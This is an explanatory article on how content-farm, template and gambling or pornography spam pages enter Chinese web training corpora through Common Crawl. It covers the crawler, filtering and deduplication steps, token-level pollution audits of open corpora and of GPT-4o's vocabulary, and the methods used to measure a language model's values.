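# Content farms and template websites in non-English training data, and their effect on the values of language models

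## How web pages become training text, and what a content farm is

A content farm is a website, or a group of websites, that mass-produces cheap pages to win search traffic or advertising money. Content farms predate today's language models and made their pages for search engines and the people who use them. Companies and research groups now first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text copied in bulk from the web, which includes content farm pages alongside newspapers, forums and encyclopedias. In Chinese and many other languages, gambling and pornography spam, template sites and machine translation make up much of the web text that programs can collect automatically.

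A model trained on poor text may write poorly. It is less clear whether such text also changes the model's values, meaning the stances, preferences and personality-like tendencies it shows consistently in its answers and actions. Answering that requires knowing how web pages become training text.

### From one page to a corpus

A hypothetical Chinese website offers washing-machine repair in the city of Luoyang. Its page has about 600 characters of general advice about drums and drain pumps, with the city's name and a phone number inserted. The site has the same page for 300 other cities.

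For this page to end up in a training corpus, a crawler has to fetch it. A crawler is a program that downloads pages and records the links on them. Most builders of open corpora do not run their own crawler. They start from Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for Mozilla, examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive.

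Common Crawl does not hold the whole web, or anything close to it. Its director and its main engineer described to Baack a database of about 25 billion addresses, as of August 2023, from which each monthly crawl takes a few billion. The choice depends mostly on a score called harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl computes for every domain v:

H(v) = Σ 1 / d(u, v)

The sum runs over all other domains u, and d(u, v) is the number of links on the shortest path from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to v's score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on. The crawl includes high-scoring domains and takes more pages from them.

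The engineer's reason for this measure was that it avoids spam better than the alternatives. For example, if a farm owner sets up 1,000 sites that all link to one another, each site gains 999 points. A respectable site that a million domains can reach in three links has about 333,000 points. If that site sells the farm one link, the same domains can reach the farm in four links, which gives it about 250,000 points. Links among the farm's own sites therefore add almost nothing, while one bought link gives the farm about three-quarters of the seller's score. The Luoyang page has a fair chance of getting in if the repair site has bought links, and a poor one otherwise.

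Spam is also the only thing Common Crawl's staff handle manually, mainly to keep the crawler from getting stuck in "domain parks", which are networks of junk pages. Otherwise they deliberately leave the archive uncurated. The director argued that researchers who want to measure hate speech need the archive to include it.

The crawler downloads HTML, the code a browser uses to lay out a page. Common Crawl publishes this HTML and, in separate files, the plain text extracted from it. For the Luoyang page, the plain text includes the advice, the menu, the phone number and a footer of links to the pages for other cities. It doesn't include the coloured banner or the flashing button, which would have shown a human visitor at once that the page was an advertisement.

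A language detector then labels the text. Common Crawl uses CLD2, which can recognise 160 languages and gives up to three for each page. Corpus builders often set their own threshold. One English corpus included only pages for which English was the detector's first guess, with a score of at least 0.65, according to its makers' reply to Leon-Leee's question *about language distribution* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Chinese is easy to label, but smaller languages are harder, especially when a close relative has far more text online. Builders can now use Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a set of test pages in 109 languages, to measure how well their detectors do on real web text.

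The next step is the quality filter, which may be a list of rules or a trained classifier. Typical rules remove pages that are very short, repeat the same line or contain words from a blocklist. A classifier is trained on examples of good and bad pages, then scores each new page. The Luoyang page would pass most sets of rules because it has complete sentences, correct grammar and no forbidden words. Baack similarly criticizes the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl, whose makers targeted pornography and leftover menu text but left in many other kinds of bad material.

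Deduplication removes pages or passages that repeat others in the corpus. The builder then mixes the web text with books, code, encyclopedias and other sources, and decides how many times training should pass over each part. If 60% of the training text comes from the web and template pages make up 2% of the web text, they are 1.2% of the training text. But if the builder has too little text in a language, such as Chinese, and trains on it four times to compensate, each template page in that language also counts four times, like everything else in it.

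*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists mostly the usual steps for processing web text, with blocklists for unsafe material as a separate step. Corpus builders differ in the order of the steps and in how strictly they apply them.

### What training does with the text

Training runs over the corpus token by token. A token is a piece of text, from part of a character to a whole phrase, that the model reads as one unit; a separate program fixes the list of tokens beforehand by repeatedly joining neighbouring pieces that often occur together. At each position t the model gives a probability p to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower the quantity

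L = − Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

In words, it makes the token x_t that came next more probable, given the tokens before it. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or why. A sentence from a court judgment counts as much as one from the Luoyang page. If all 301 versions of the Luoyang page survive deduplication, the phrasing they share counts 301 times as much as it would from a single version.

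This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that only continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant with set manners and limits. In the best-known method, as Baack describes it, paid workers write ideal answers and rank several of the model's replies from best to worst, and further training then favours the kind of reply they ranked highly. Because post-training works directly on what a model will and will not say, it may hide or undo a tendency from pretraining.

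Pretraining a large model from scratch costs far more than most university groups can spend. Many of them instead use continued pretraining, in which they take a finished model, train it further on next-token prediction with text they choose, and compare it before and after. This is an imperfect substitute because the model sees the new text all together at the end, whereas in real pretraining that text would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

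### Four kinds of cheap page, and who pays for them

A hypothetical content farm might publish 400 articles a day under headings such as "Can you eat persimmons with yoghurt?", each with two advertisements above an answer that nobody has checked. The term "content farm" covers the publisher and the whole business. The other three terms describe ways of making a page without writing it, and a single farm may use all of them.

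The pages of a template site share one fixed text with only names, places or keywords changed, as on the Luoyang repair site. A spliced article joins passages from several other pages, often with words swapped to make it look original. For example, an article on the Mid-Autumn Festival might take its opening from a school website, its history from an encyclopedia and its recipe from a blog, with "moon" changed to "lunar disc" throughout. Machine-translated filler is low-value text that a publisher has translated automatically into many languages and put online with little or no editing. An English list called "Ten signs that your cat is bored" might appear in forty languages on the same afternoon, with "bored" mistranslated in some of them as "drilled".

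Advertising pays for much of this content. An advertising company places ads on a page and pays the owner a small sum for each view or click, largely regardless of the surrounding text. Referral fees bring in more per visitor. A shop, lender or online casino pays the site when somebody follows a link from it and then buys something or opens an account. A site can also earn money without visitors by charging other sites for links to them. These sites buy links to rank higher in search results, which depend partly on links between sites, and the purchased links also raise them in Common Crawl's ranking.

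Whatever the source of income, each page earns very little and another costs almost nothing to make, so the owner gains by adding pages but hardly by improving them. This business is especially attractive in small languages, because machine translation is nearly free and a bad page has little competition for the top search results when few websites exist in the language.

Deduplication removes some of these pages more reliably than others. A common method cuts each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words and divides the number of runs that two pages share by the number of different runs in the two together. If the result is above roughly 0.8, the filter removes one of the pages. If a template site changes one word in fifty, each change affects five runs, so 10% of the runs differ and the overlap is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, which is just high enough for removal. If the site changes one word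 in ten, half the runs differ, the overlap drops to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and all 301 pages stay. A spliced article with equal parts from five sources, each as long as the article itself, has an overlap of only 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, with each source. A translation shares no runs with its original. Deduplication therefore works reasonably well against templates that change few words but poorly against splicing and translation, so removing those pages depends mostly on the quality filter.

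### Why good text is scarce in some languages

Zhang and colleagues estimated each language's share of Common Crawl from the label on each record, treating the first language listed as the page's main one. English made up 45.14% and Chinese 5.19%. One monthly crawl contains about 20 terabytes of uncompressed plain text, so these shares correspond to roughly 9 terabytes of English and 1 of Chinese.

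Counts of the whole web differ from this one and from each other. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) quotes the tracking firm W3Techs, which puts Chinese at 1.3% and English at nearly half. *www state of multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, puts the two languages almost level.

| Source | What it covers | English | Chinese |
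|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Records in Common Crawl | 45.14% | 5.19% |
| W3Techs, in The Next Web | Web content, by website | about 49% | 1.3% |
| OBDILCI | Pages on the whole web | 20.08% | 19.04% |
| OBDILCI | Pages on the million most visited sites | 21.77% | 2.77% |

Part of the gap exists because W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, and a site may have one page or a million. Nobody knows the size of the whole web, so any percentage of it relies heavily on estimates. But if OBDILCI's estimate is close to right, Common Crawl contains about a quarter as much Chinese text as an even sample of the web would.

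The way Common Crawl collects pages may favour English. Its machines are in the United States, so a site that exists in several languages may serve them the English version. Its ranking by links also favours domains that many others already link to. The engineer told Baack that with more time and resources, he would first work on broadening the coverage of languages and regions.

Much Chinese writing is also out of crawlers' reach. A lot of what would be on a blog or news site elsewhere is published inside WeChat, a messaging app with its own publishing system, or on the video app Douyin. The Next Web reports that neither shares its data with outside developers, who then rely on poorer sources. In *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”* ("Breaking through the data bottleneck of large AI models"), an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Li Xingteng, Feng Feng and Huang Liqiang (2025) put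 the amount of English text at about eight times the amount of Chinese, which is close to the ratio in Common Crawl. They add that good Chinese text is hard to get in bulk from public sources, that much research output is closed, and that companies unsure who owns a text prefer to collect their own data and not share it. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) write in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* that the shortage of good Chinese text often limits how well Chinese models perform.

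The journalist Zeyi Yang, quoted at length in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024), described what remains on the open web as either the officially approved way of talking about China or spam that drowns out real conversation. That division is surely too simple, but those two kinds of text are the easiest for a crawler to find.

Chinese authorities have begun to supply text themselves. In September 2026 the Cybersecurity Association of China announced the fourth version of a basic corpus of the Chinese internet, according to the technology site IT之家 (*中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布*, 2026). The corpus is 120 gigabytes, about an eighth of the Chinese text in one monthly crawl, so model builders who want terabytes of Chinese text still have to get it from the web.

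### How researchers measure a model's values

A tendency counts as a value here only if it recurs when the researcher rewords the question or changes the setting, so a single odd answer is not enough. Researchers commonly use four kinds of test.

The simplest way to measure a model's values is to ask it many stance questions, such as "Should the state decide what newspapers may print? Agree or disagree", repeat each one many times, and tally the replies. But small changes in the wording, or in the order of the options, can reverse a reply. Assistants also often decline to answer or set out both sides, so the tally covers only the questions on which the model took a position.

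Comparing paired answers is closer to ordinary use. The researcher puts one open question to two models, or to the same model in two languages, and a judge decides which answer is more favourable to, say, a particular government. If there is no real difference, each side should win about half the time. The result depends heavily on the judge, who may be a person with opinions or another language model trained on much the same web text. The result is also relative. A model that wins 60% of the comparisons is more favourable to that government than the other model, but both may be unfair.

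In a personality questionnaire borrowed from psychology, the model rates statements such as "I lose my temper easily" from 1 to 5, and the researcher adds up the ratings to score traits such as agreeableness. Psychologists trust these questionnaires because people's answers correlate somewhat with their behavior. That correlation is doubtful for a language model, which has no past behavior to report and has very probably seen both the questionnaire and its scoring key in pretraining.

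Safety tests measure what a model does when a user asks for help with something harmful, or when the model has a chance to break a rule during a task. They come closest to measuring behaviour that matters in practice, but they don't separate inclination from skill. A model confused by bad text may comply with a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or may look safe because it can't produce usable instructions, even though its preferences haven't changed in either case.

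All four raise the question of whose norms determine the right answers. *CVC*, a collection of Chinese value rules for testing and adjusting models, argues that current evaluation has a Western cultural bias. This is a practical problem for research on Chinese web text, because a test built on American norms could score a model as distorted when its values have only become more Chinese.

### Three links to test

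To show that content farms change the values of models, researchers need separate evidence that the text was in the crawl, that somebody trained a model on it, and that the training changed what the model favours or does.

The presence of content farms in Common Crawl is the easiest thing to establish, because the crawl is public and anyone can count what is in it. Their use in training is much harder to establish, because builders work from filtered versions of the crawl and several of the best-known companies publish nothing about their training text. Outsiders have to infer it from traces, such as phrases in a model's vocabulary or passages it can reproduce. These inferences can easily go wrong. Yang reported how many of the longest Chinese entries in an OpenAI vocabulary came from spam sites, and a Language Log post mistook that figure for the share of spam in the model's Chinese training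 text. A commenter, Dominik Lukes, pointed out that the text used to build a vocabulary and the text used to train the model are separate collections.

The third claim is often stated confidently. Li Dong (2024), of the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* ("Reflections on building a Chinese AI corpus") that the political stance of a model's replies depends mainly on its training corpus. Li Xingteng and colleagues hold that models trained on English text inevitably lean towards mainstream Western values, and give no experiment in support. Both may be right, but a Chinese model and an American one also differ in their post-training, their makers and the laws that apply to them, so comparing finished products cannot isolate the effect of the training text. Isolating it would require two otherwise identical models, one trained further on junk Chinese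 text and the other on an equal amount of ordinary Chinese text, with the same post-training afterwards. The ordinary text is needed as a control because any further training changes a model somewhat, and without it researchers could not separate the effect of junk Chinese from the effect of more Chinese.

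## Spam in the Chinese web crawl from 2021 to 2026

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University or Alibaba, published a count of the spam in Chinese web text. Users had found gambling and pornography phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary, and the group wanted to know how much text of that kind the corpora contain. They found that spam accounted for 79.52% of the long Chinese tokens in Common Crawl's February 2026 crawl. Spam's shares of Chinese pages and of Chinese text were probably much lower, because of how a program builds a vocabulary and what the group chose to count.

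### How a repeated phrase becomes one token

Most language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, originally a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to text. Their program starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbours, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. It stops after a number of joins that the builder has chosen. (Many newer programs start from bytes, three to a Chinese character, but work the same way.)

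Suppose that 1,000 spam pages each contain the phrase 在线观看 ("watch online") once. Ordinary pages contain 在线 ("online") another 300 times and 观看 ("watch") another 200 times. If no other pair is as common, the program makes these joins:

| Join | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 在 + 线 | 1,300 | 在线 |
| 2 | 观 + 看 | 1,200 | 观看 |
| 3 | 在线 + 观看 | 1,000 | 在线观看 |

After three joins the whole phrase is a single token. A phrase like 观看日落 ("watch the sunset"), which might occur five times, stays split into several tokens because thousands of other pairs are more frequent. The vocabulary therefore lists what a corpus repeats most, so people can find spam phrases in it without knowing in advance which ones to look for.

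Looking for spam in a tokenizer's vocabulary works much better in Chinese than in English. Sennrich and colleagues' program never joins pieces across a word boundary, so "watch online free" would remain three tokens however often it occurred. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a long phrase can become a single token. Zhang and colleagues built vocabularies of 150,000 tokens from Chinese and English web text and counted 76,404 polluted tokens (those that come from spam) in the Chinese one and 413 in the English one. They warn that this does not show English is cleaner, because English spam could appear in the vocabulary only as fragments such as "casino".

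### From a corpus to a percentage

The audit program first samples a corpus by reading from the start until it has enough text. In a test on Common Crawl, this was 22 times faster than picking documents at random, and the two samples recovered almost the same share of the corpus's tokens, 69.79% and 70.19%. The sample might be less typical if the corpus's makers had sorted it by source or date, which the test did not cover.

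The program then builds a vocabulary from the sample by byte-pair encoding and counts how often each token occurs.

The program then fetches web search results for each token, and a language model, GLM-4-32B, uses them to label the token as normal content, adult content, online gambling, online gaming, online video, or "anomalous", which covers odd or incomplete phrases. The search results are necessary because a lot of spam looks harmless. For example, 菲律宾 means "the Philippines" and 申博 can mean "apply for a PhD", but 菲律宾申博 is a gambling brand. A filter that blocked either term alone would remove ordinary pages.

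Finally, the program adds up the counts:

P = Σ n(t) over polluted tokens / Σ n(t) over all tokens

Here n(t) is the number of times token t occurs in the sample, and both sums include only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. All five categories other than normal content count as polluted.

Zhang and colleagues checked the sampling by comparing samples of different sizes with an unsampled corpus. A sample of 0.25% contained 76.83% of the full corpus's tokens, and its shares by category had a weighted relative error of 4.25%. At that error, a category with a true share of 50% would be overestimated or underestimated by about two percentage points. The sample also cut the running time by a factor of 148.

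The accuracy of the labelling is harder to judge. The classifier agreed with human experts on 97.32% of test tokens, and changing the search engine or its region lowered this by at most about one percentage point. But the test tokens came from OpenAI's vocabulary, which the same group had labelled for an earlier paper. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* that 76.73% of their labelled examples were normal, so always answering "normal" would be right about three times in four. The rarer phrases in a raw crawl may also be harder to classify than the entries in a commercial vocabulary.

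Zhang and colleagues tested how much the remaining errors could affect their results by changing 2.68% of the labels at random. Their totals for Common Crawl changed by at most 1.55 percentage points, which hardly matters for a reading of 35% or 80%. Such errors matter a great deal for low readings, because they would produce a reading of 2.68% in a corpus with no spam.

### Why repetitive spam inflates the share

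Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so the three-character rule excludes most of an ordinary article from the count. It excludes much less of a spam page, which may consist almost entirely of long stock phrases.

In a hypothetical collection of 100 pages, 90 are articles of 800 characters with 20 long tokens each, and the other ten are spam pages that each list 400 four-character phrases. Spam makes up 10% of the pages and 18% of the text (16,000 of 88,000 characters). But the spam pages contain 4,000 of the 5,800 long tokens, so the audit's formula would give 69%.

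Some of the inflation comes from mostly legitimate pages. The 2025 paper describes a Chinese news page with normal main text but gambling phrases at the beginning and end, probably because somebody had tampered with the site. One of these phrases, 大发快三, the name of a lottery game, occurs 67 times. By the audit's method, that phrase alone would add 67 polluted tokens, while the news would add perhaps a few dozen normal ones.

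In clean corpora, by contrast, the count is too low because it leaves out any spam phrase too rare to become a token. The percentages are therefore useful for distinguishing heavily polluted text from fairly clean text, but they exaggerate the difference between the two.

The only page-level figure for comparison comes from ROOTS, a multilingual corpus that the BigScience research project built partly from Common Crawl text. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that discarded a page if too many of its words were on a list of pornographic terms. The filter removed about 1% of the pages in each language. It must have missed many pages, since the lists left out any word with an innocent use, but the figure is still a reason not to read 80% as a share of pages.

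### Eleven corpora compared

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 11 open corpora, or to their Chinese parts. The table shows the percentages for long tokens. It omits the gaming and video categories, whose percentages are small in every corpus except for video in OSCAR (5.02%).

| Corpus | Origin of the text | All pollution | Adult | Gambling | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Common Crawl, sorted by language | 83.38 | 76.10 | 0.56 | 1.53 |
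| mC4 | Common Crawl, filtered by Google | 25.41 | 0.31 | 23.17 | 1.15 |
| HPLT | Internet Archive and Common Crawl | 4.95 | 1.95 | 1.61 | 0.43 |
| CulturaX | mC4 and OSCAR, cleaned again | 3.36 | 0.15 | 2.45 | 0.42 |
| ChineseWebText | Common Crawl | 2.35 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| ROOTS | One part of the Chinese text | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
| WanJuan | Web pages, books, patents, exams | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
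| MAP-CC | Chinese part of Common Crawl | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| SkyPile | Chinese web pages | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| CCI3 | Selected Chinese websites | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| WuDao | Chinese web pages and other sources | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

OSCAR's figure is so high partly because its makers leave the cleaning to users. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, labelled each document so that users could decide which to keep. The release that Zhang and colleagues audited also has a detector for adult content, according to the OSCAR project's *OSCAR 23.01 Release*. A model builder who used those labels to filter the corpus would train on much cleaner text than the table suggests.

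mC4 has almost no adult content but a great deal of gambling, and its filter probably explains why. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, combined 71 monthly crawls, removed repeated lines, and discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. A list like that catches pornography. It does not catch the names of lotteries and casinos. The authors then trained Google's multilingual model mT5 on mC4, so in this case there is no doubt that a company used the text for training.

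Further cleaning evidently helps. CulturaX is a cleaned combination of mC4 and OSCAR, the two most polluted corpora in the table, and its pollution rate is 3.36%. ChineseWebText allows a closer comparison because it has both a full version and a smaller one with only the pages that a quality classifier scored highly. Pollution falls from 2.35% in the full version to 0.50% in the smaller one, and gambling from 0.22% to 0.02%, while adult content stays at 0.05%. Most of the drop is in the anomalous category, where the examples from the full version are scraps of page menus such as "previous post".

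Zhang and colleagues present ROOTS as a second, weaker case of the same effect, with 2.02% in one version and 1.37% in another. The difference probably has little to do with spam. The name of the first version, "uncorpus", matches a collection of United Nations documents that Laurençon and colleagues list among their Chinese sources. Ziemski, Junczys-Dowmunt and Pouliquen, in *The United Nations Parallel Corpus v1.0*, describe that collection as official papers from 1990 to 2014 with manual translations. The polluted tokens that the audit found only in this version include "sex tourism", "UN Web TV" and "Kenya and", phrases one would expect in UN reports.

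The cleanest corpora show similar false alarms. One of WuDao's adult tokens is a medical phrase about erectile dysfunction, and one of CCI3's means "sexual characteristics". So the order of the last five corpora in the table, which all lie between 0.50% and 0.75%, means very little, but obvious spam is far rarer in them than in OSCAR or mC4.

### Two figures for mC4

The 2025 paper estimated mC4's pollution at 3.13%, and a direct count, possible because mC4 is public, gave 2.14%. The 2026 audit put it at 25.41%. The 2025 paper's method estimates how often a token occurs from its position in the vocabulary, which works because byte-pair encoding joins frequent pairs first. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already used this ordering in *Data Mixture Inference* to infer which languages a vocabulary's training text contained.

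The two papers' results most likely differ because they use different denominators. The 2025 paper weighted each token by its length and divided by all Chinese tokens, including the short ones that make up most normal prose. The 2026 audit divided by long tokens only. In the 100-page example, the first method gives 18% and the second gives 69%. If polluted and normal long tokens have about the same average length, the two mC4 results agree when long tokens make up 8–12% of the Chinese text, which is plausible.

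Neither paper discusses the discrepancy, and other differences may contribute to it. For example, the 2025 vocabulary came from a mixture of English and Chinese, which left less room for long Chinese phrases. The 2–3% figure is the better estimate of how much of mC4 is spam, because it covers all of the text, as training does, rather than only the long phrases.

### Six February crawls

Zhang and colleagues sampled 1% of the Chinese text, about 10 gigabytes, from each of Common Crawl's February crawls from 2021 to 2026. The percentages again refer to long tokens.

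| February crawl | All pollution | Adult | Gambling | Gaming | Video | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.35 | 24.73 | 5.31 | 0.40 | 3.93 | 0.98 |
| 2022 | 61.87 | 54.53 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 4.75 | 1.38 |
| 2023 | 62.90 | 55.86 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 4.89 | 1.37 |
| 2024 | 34.83 | 28.01 | 1.48 | 0.33 | 3.86 | 1.16 |
| 2025 | 38.01 | 30.53 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 5.05 | 1.47 |
| 2026 | 79.52 | 68.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 8.39 | 2.12 |

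The total more than doubled over the period, although it almost halved between 2023 and 2024 before doubling between 2025 and 2026. One crawl a year is too little to separate a trend from chance, such as whether the crawler happened to reach a few large networks of pornography sites that month. OSCAR's text comes from the crawl of November and December 2022, and its share is 83.38%, about 20 points above the crawls of February 2022 and February 2023. Either neighbouring crawls differ a lot or OSCAR's processing raised the share. The high figure for 2026 may come from an unusual crawl.

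The mC4 results allow a very rough conversion from long tokens to text. mC4 had 34 polluted long tokens for every 100 normal ones, and polluted phrases made up 2–3% of its Chinese text. If the same relationship held in Common Crawl, polluted phrases would have made up about 3–5% of its Chinese text in 2021 and 20–27% in 2026. The relationship may well differ in unfiltered text, so these estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Even so, if polluted phrases made up a fifth of the text, they would be a serious problem for anyone who trained on the crawl without filtering it.

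Gambling's share fell over the same period. The growth of adult content explains part of the fall, because the shares add up to 100%, but gambling tokens also became rarer relative to normal long tokens, from about 8 per 100 in 2021 to 1 per 100 in 2026. Zhang and colleagues call the decline consistent with tougher Chinese enforcement against cross-border gambling. The timing fits, but they do not test this explanation, and gambling firms may instead have moved their advertising to places that Common Crawl does not reach.

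### Why keyword lists go stale

The easiest defence against spam is a list of forbidden phrases. To see how long such a list would stay useful, Zhang and colleagues compared the tokens of consecutive years, using the overlap measure that deduplication applies to pages. The last column of the table converts the overlap for all tokens into the share that remains from one year to the next, assuming both years have the same number of tokens.

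| Category | Overlap, 100 most frequent tokens | Overlap, all tokens | Tokens that survive a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.39 | 0.48 | 65% |
| Video | 0.60 | 0.31 | 47% |
| Adult | 0.43 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Anomalous | 0.25 | 0.18 | 31% |
| Gambling | 0.17 | 0.15 | 26% |

Some of this turnover comes from sampling, since a rare phrase can miss the vocabulary one year and enter it the next without any change on the web. But sampling affects normal tokens too, and only half as many adult tokens survive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blocked sites keep coming back under new names. Gambling brands such as 乐橙体育 ("Lecheng Sports") appear only briefly, while general words such as 娱乐城 ("casino") persist.

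An old list would still help somewhat against pornography. The overlap of 0.43 among the 100 most frequent adult tokens means about 60 of them remain a year later, and stock phrases such as 国产精品 ("domestic premium content") recur throughout the period. The list would fail quickly against gambling, because even the most frequent gambling phrases change.

A list made for one corpus also transfers poorly to another. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 open corpora, 96.4% occur in only one corpus, and 252 occur in eight or more. These numbers somewhat overstate the variety because variants of the same phrase count as separate tokens. For example, 王者荣耀, the name of the game Honor of Kings, is among the 252, but ChineseWebText also has a version with a stray "n" in front, which counts as a token found in no other corpus. The definition of pollution is also broad, since it includes the name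 of a legal game.

### Text that counts as normal

The Luoyang repair page from the previous section would pass this audit. Its long tokens would be phrases like 洗衣机 ("washing machine") and 联系我们 ("contact us"), and Zhang and colleagues' classifier labels the latter as normal content. Three hundred copies of the page would make the corpus look slightly cleaner, because they would add normal tokens and no polluted ones.

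An article spliced together from others is just as hard to detect, because it uses the same phrases they do. Swapping words may produce strange combinations, but each is too rare to become a token. WuDao or SkyPile could therefore have a low reading and still contain any amount of fluent filler.

The method also doesn't cover political slant. Zhang and colleagues note that slant usually depends on the whole sentence, and they recommend other methods for detecting it. A slogan copied by thousands of news sites would become a token as easily as 在线观看 does, and the classifier would most likely label it normal, because none of the six categories is political.

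## Gambling and pornography phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary and outputs

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about twice as many as GPT-4. The next day Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, pulled the 100 longest Chinese tokens from the public list. Only three were phrases that people use in everyday conversation, according to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024). The rest came from gambling or pornography, and the longest was an ad for free Japanese porn videos.

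OpenAI had enlarged the vocabulary partly to make languages other than English cheaper to process. Users often pay by the token, so a common phrase costs them less as one token than as five. In Chinese, however, many of the phrases that became cheaper were ones that hardly any customer would type.

The longest tokens in some other languages contained less spam. Deedy Das, an investor who had worked on Google Search, found names such as "Narendra" and "Pakistan" among the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens, and guessed that few spammers use those languages. One user reported gambling and porn phrases in Korean, but KWillets, a commenter on Language Log, thought most of the longest Korean tokens came from ordinary language, such as common verbs with formal endings.

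Some of this spam also appears on respectable sites. MIT Technology Review cites a search-results page on the US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese porn site. At least five of GPT-4o's tokens contained the porn site's name. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. It later used the same vocabulary for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss.

### Counting the polluted tokens

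For their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues had twelve native speakers label the Chinese tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary. When a phrase was unclear, the labellers searched for it on Google and checked whether at least three of the first five results were gambling or porn pages. They marked 773 of the roughly 1,660 tokens with three or more characters (46.6%) as polluted. Of these, 459 were related to gambling and 219 to adult content.

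The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' published version has a lower figure, with gambling and pornography at just over 23% of long tokens. That figure probably describes their full set of labelled tokens, which includes many with only two characters. Of the 3,920 tokens in that set, 912 (23.3%) are polluted. The results table in the published version still has 46.6% for long tokens.

The group then used a trained classifier to label the vocabularies of other companies' models. In the table below, the last column is calculated from the two before it, except for GPT-4, where the figure is a direct count from the vocabulary.

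| Vocabulary | Polluted long tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | All long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% | about 1,660 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% | about 7,000 |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% | about 4,800 |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% | about 7,600 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% | about 10,000 |
| Llama 3 and MiniCPM | 6 each | 5.77% | about 104 each |
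| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | about 1,250 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% | 23 |

The 23 tokens are far too few to support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the zero for GPT-4 may indicate clean training text. Nearly all are software terms, such as the words for "database", "server" and "verification code", and one is the name of a Microsoft font. They probably come from program code and its comments. GPT-4's vocabulary has almost no long phrases from Chinese websites of any kind, so the absence of spam phrases is not evidence of what was on the web pages in its training text.

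The low figures for Chinese companies are also hard to interpret. Qwen's developers, for example, started from GPT-4's vocabulary and added common Chinese characters and words, so their vocabulary doesn't simply reflect what appears most often in a web crawl. Still, the table shows that developers other than OpenAI built vocabularies with thousands of long Chinese tokens and very little spam.

One of GLM-4's few polluted tokens is a cooking instruction, 锅内倒入植物油烧热 ("pour vegetable oil into the wok and heat it"), rather than a gambling or pornography phrase. It probably became a token because recipe sites copied it from one another.

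### From a token's rank to its frequency

OpenAI does not publish its training text, but the order of its vocabulary contains some information about it, because byte-pair encoding adds frequent phrases before rare ones. Zhang and colleagues' estimate starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. For the token at position i, they assume a frequency of

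F(i) = a · i^b

Here b is negative, and would be −1 if Zipf's law held exactly. Taking logarithms gives log F = log a + b · log i, which is a straight line. The group built vocabularies from open corpora, where they could count every token, and fitted three such lines. About half the tokens lie below the middle line, 1% below the lowest and 99.9% below the highest. The middle line estimates F from the token's position alone for a corpus that outsiders cannot see, and the other two lines give a range.

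They applied this to the name of a Japanese porn performer, which is a single token at position 185,946. On the middle line, with each token weighted by its length, the name makes up an estimated 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They then collected spam pages containing the name from Common Crawl and measured its share of the text on those pages. The paper does not report that share, but its result implies about 0.017%, or one mention in every 29,000 characters. Dividing 0.000085% by 0.017% gives 0.5%, their estimate of how much of GPT-4o's Chinese training text comes from such pages.

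They chose this name because three fragments of it are also tokens and occur in no other phrase, which made a check possible. They added such pages to the Pile, an open and largely English corpus, at a ratio of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. The name landed at position 181,497, and both it and its fragments were close to their positions in OpenAI's list. Higher or lower ratios gave clearly different positions. However, the estimate is 0.5% of OpenAI's Chinese text, while the check used 0.5% of a largely English corpus. If Chinese made up 5% of OpenAI's text, the estimate would be 0.025% of the whole, a twentieth of the ratio used in the check.

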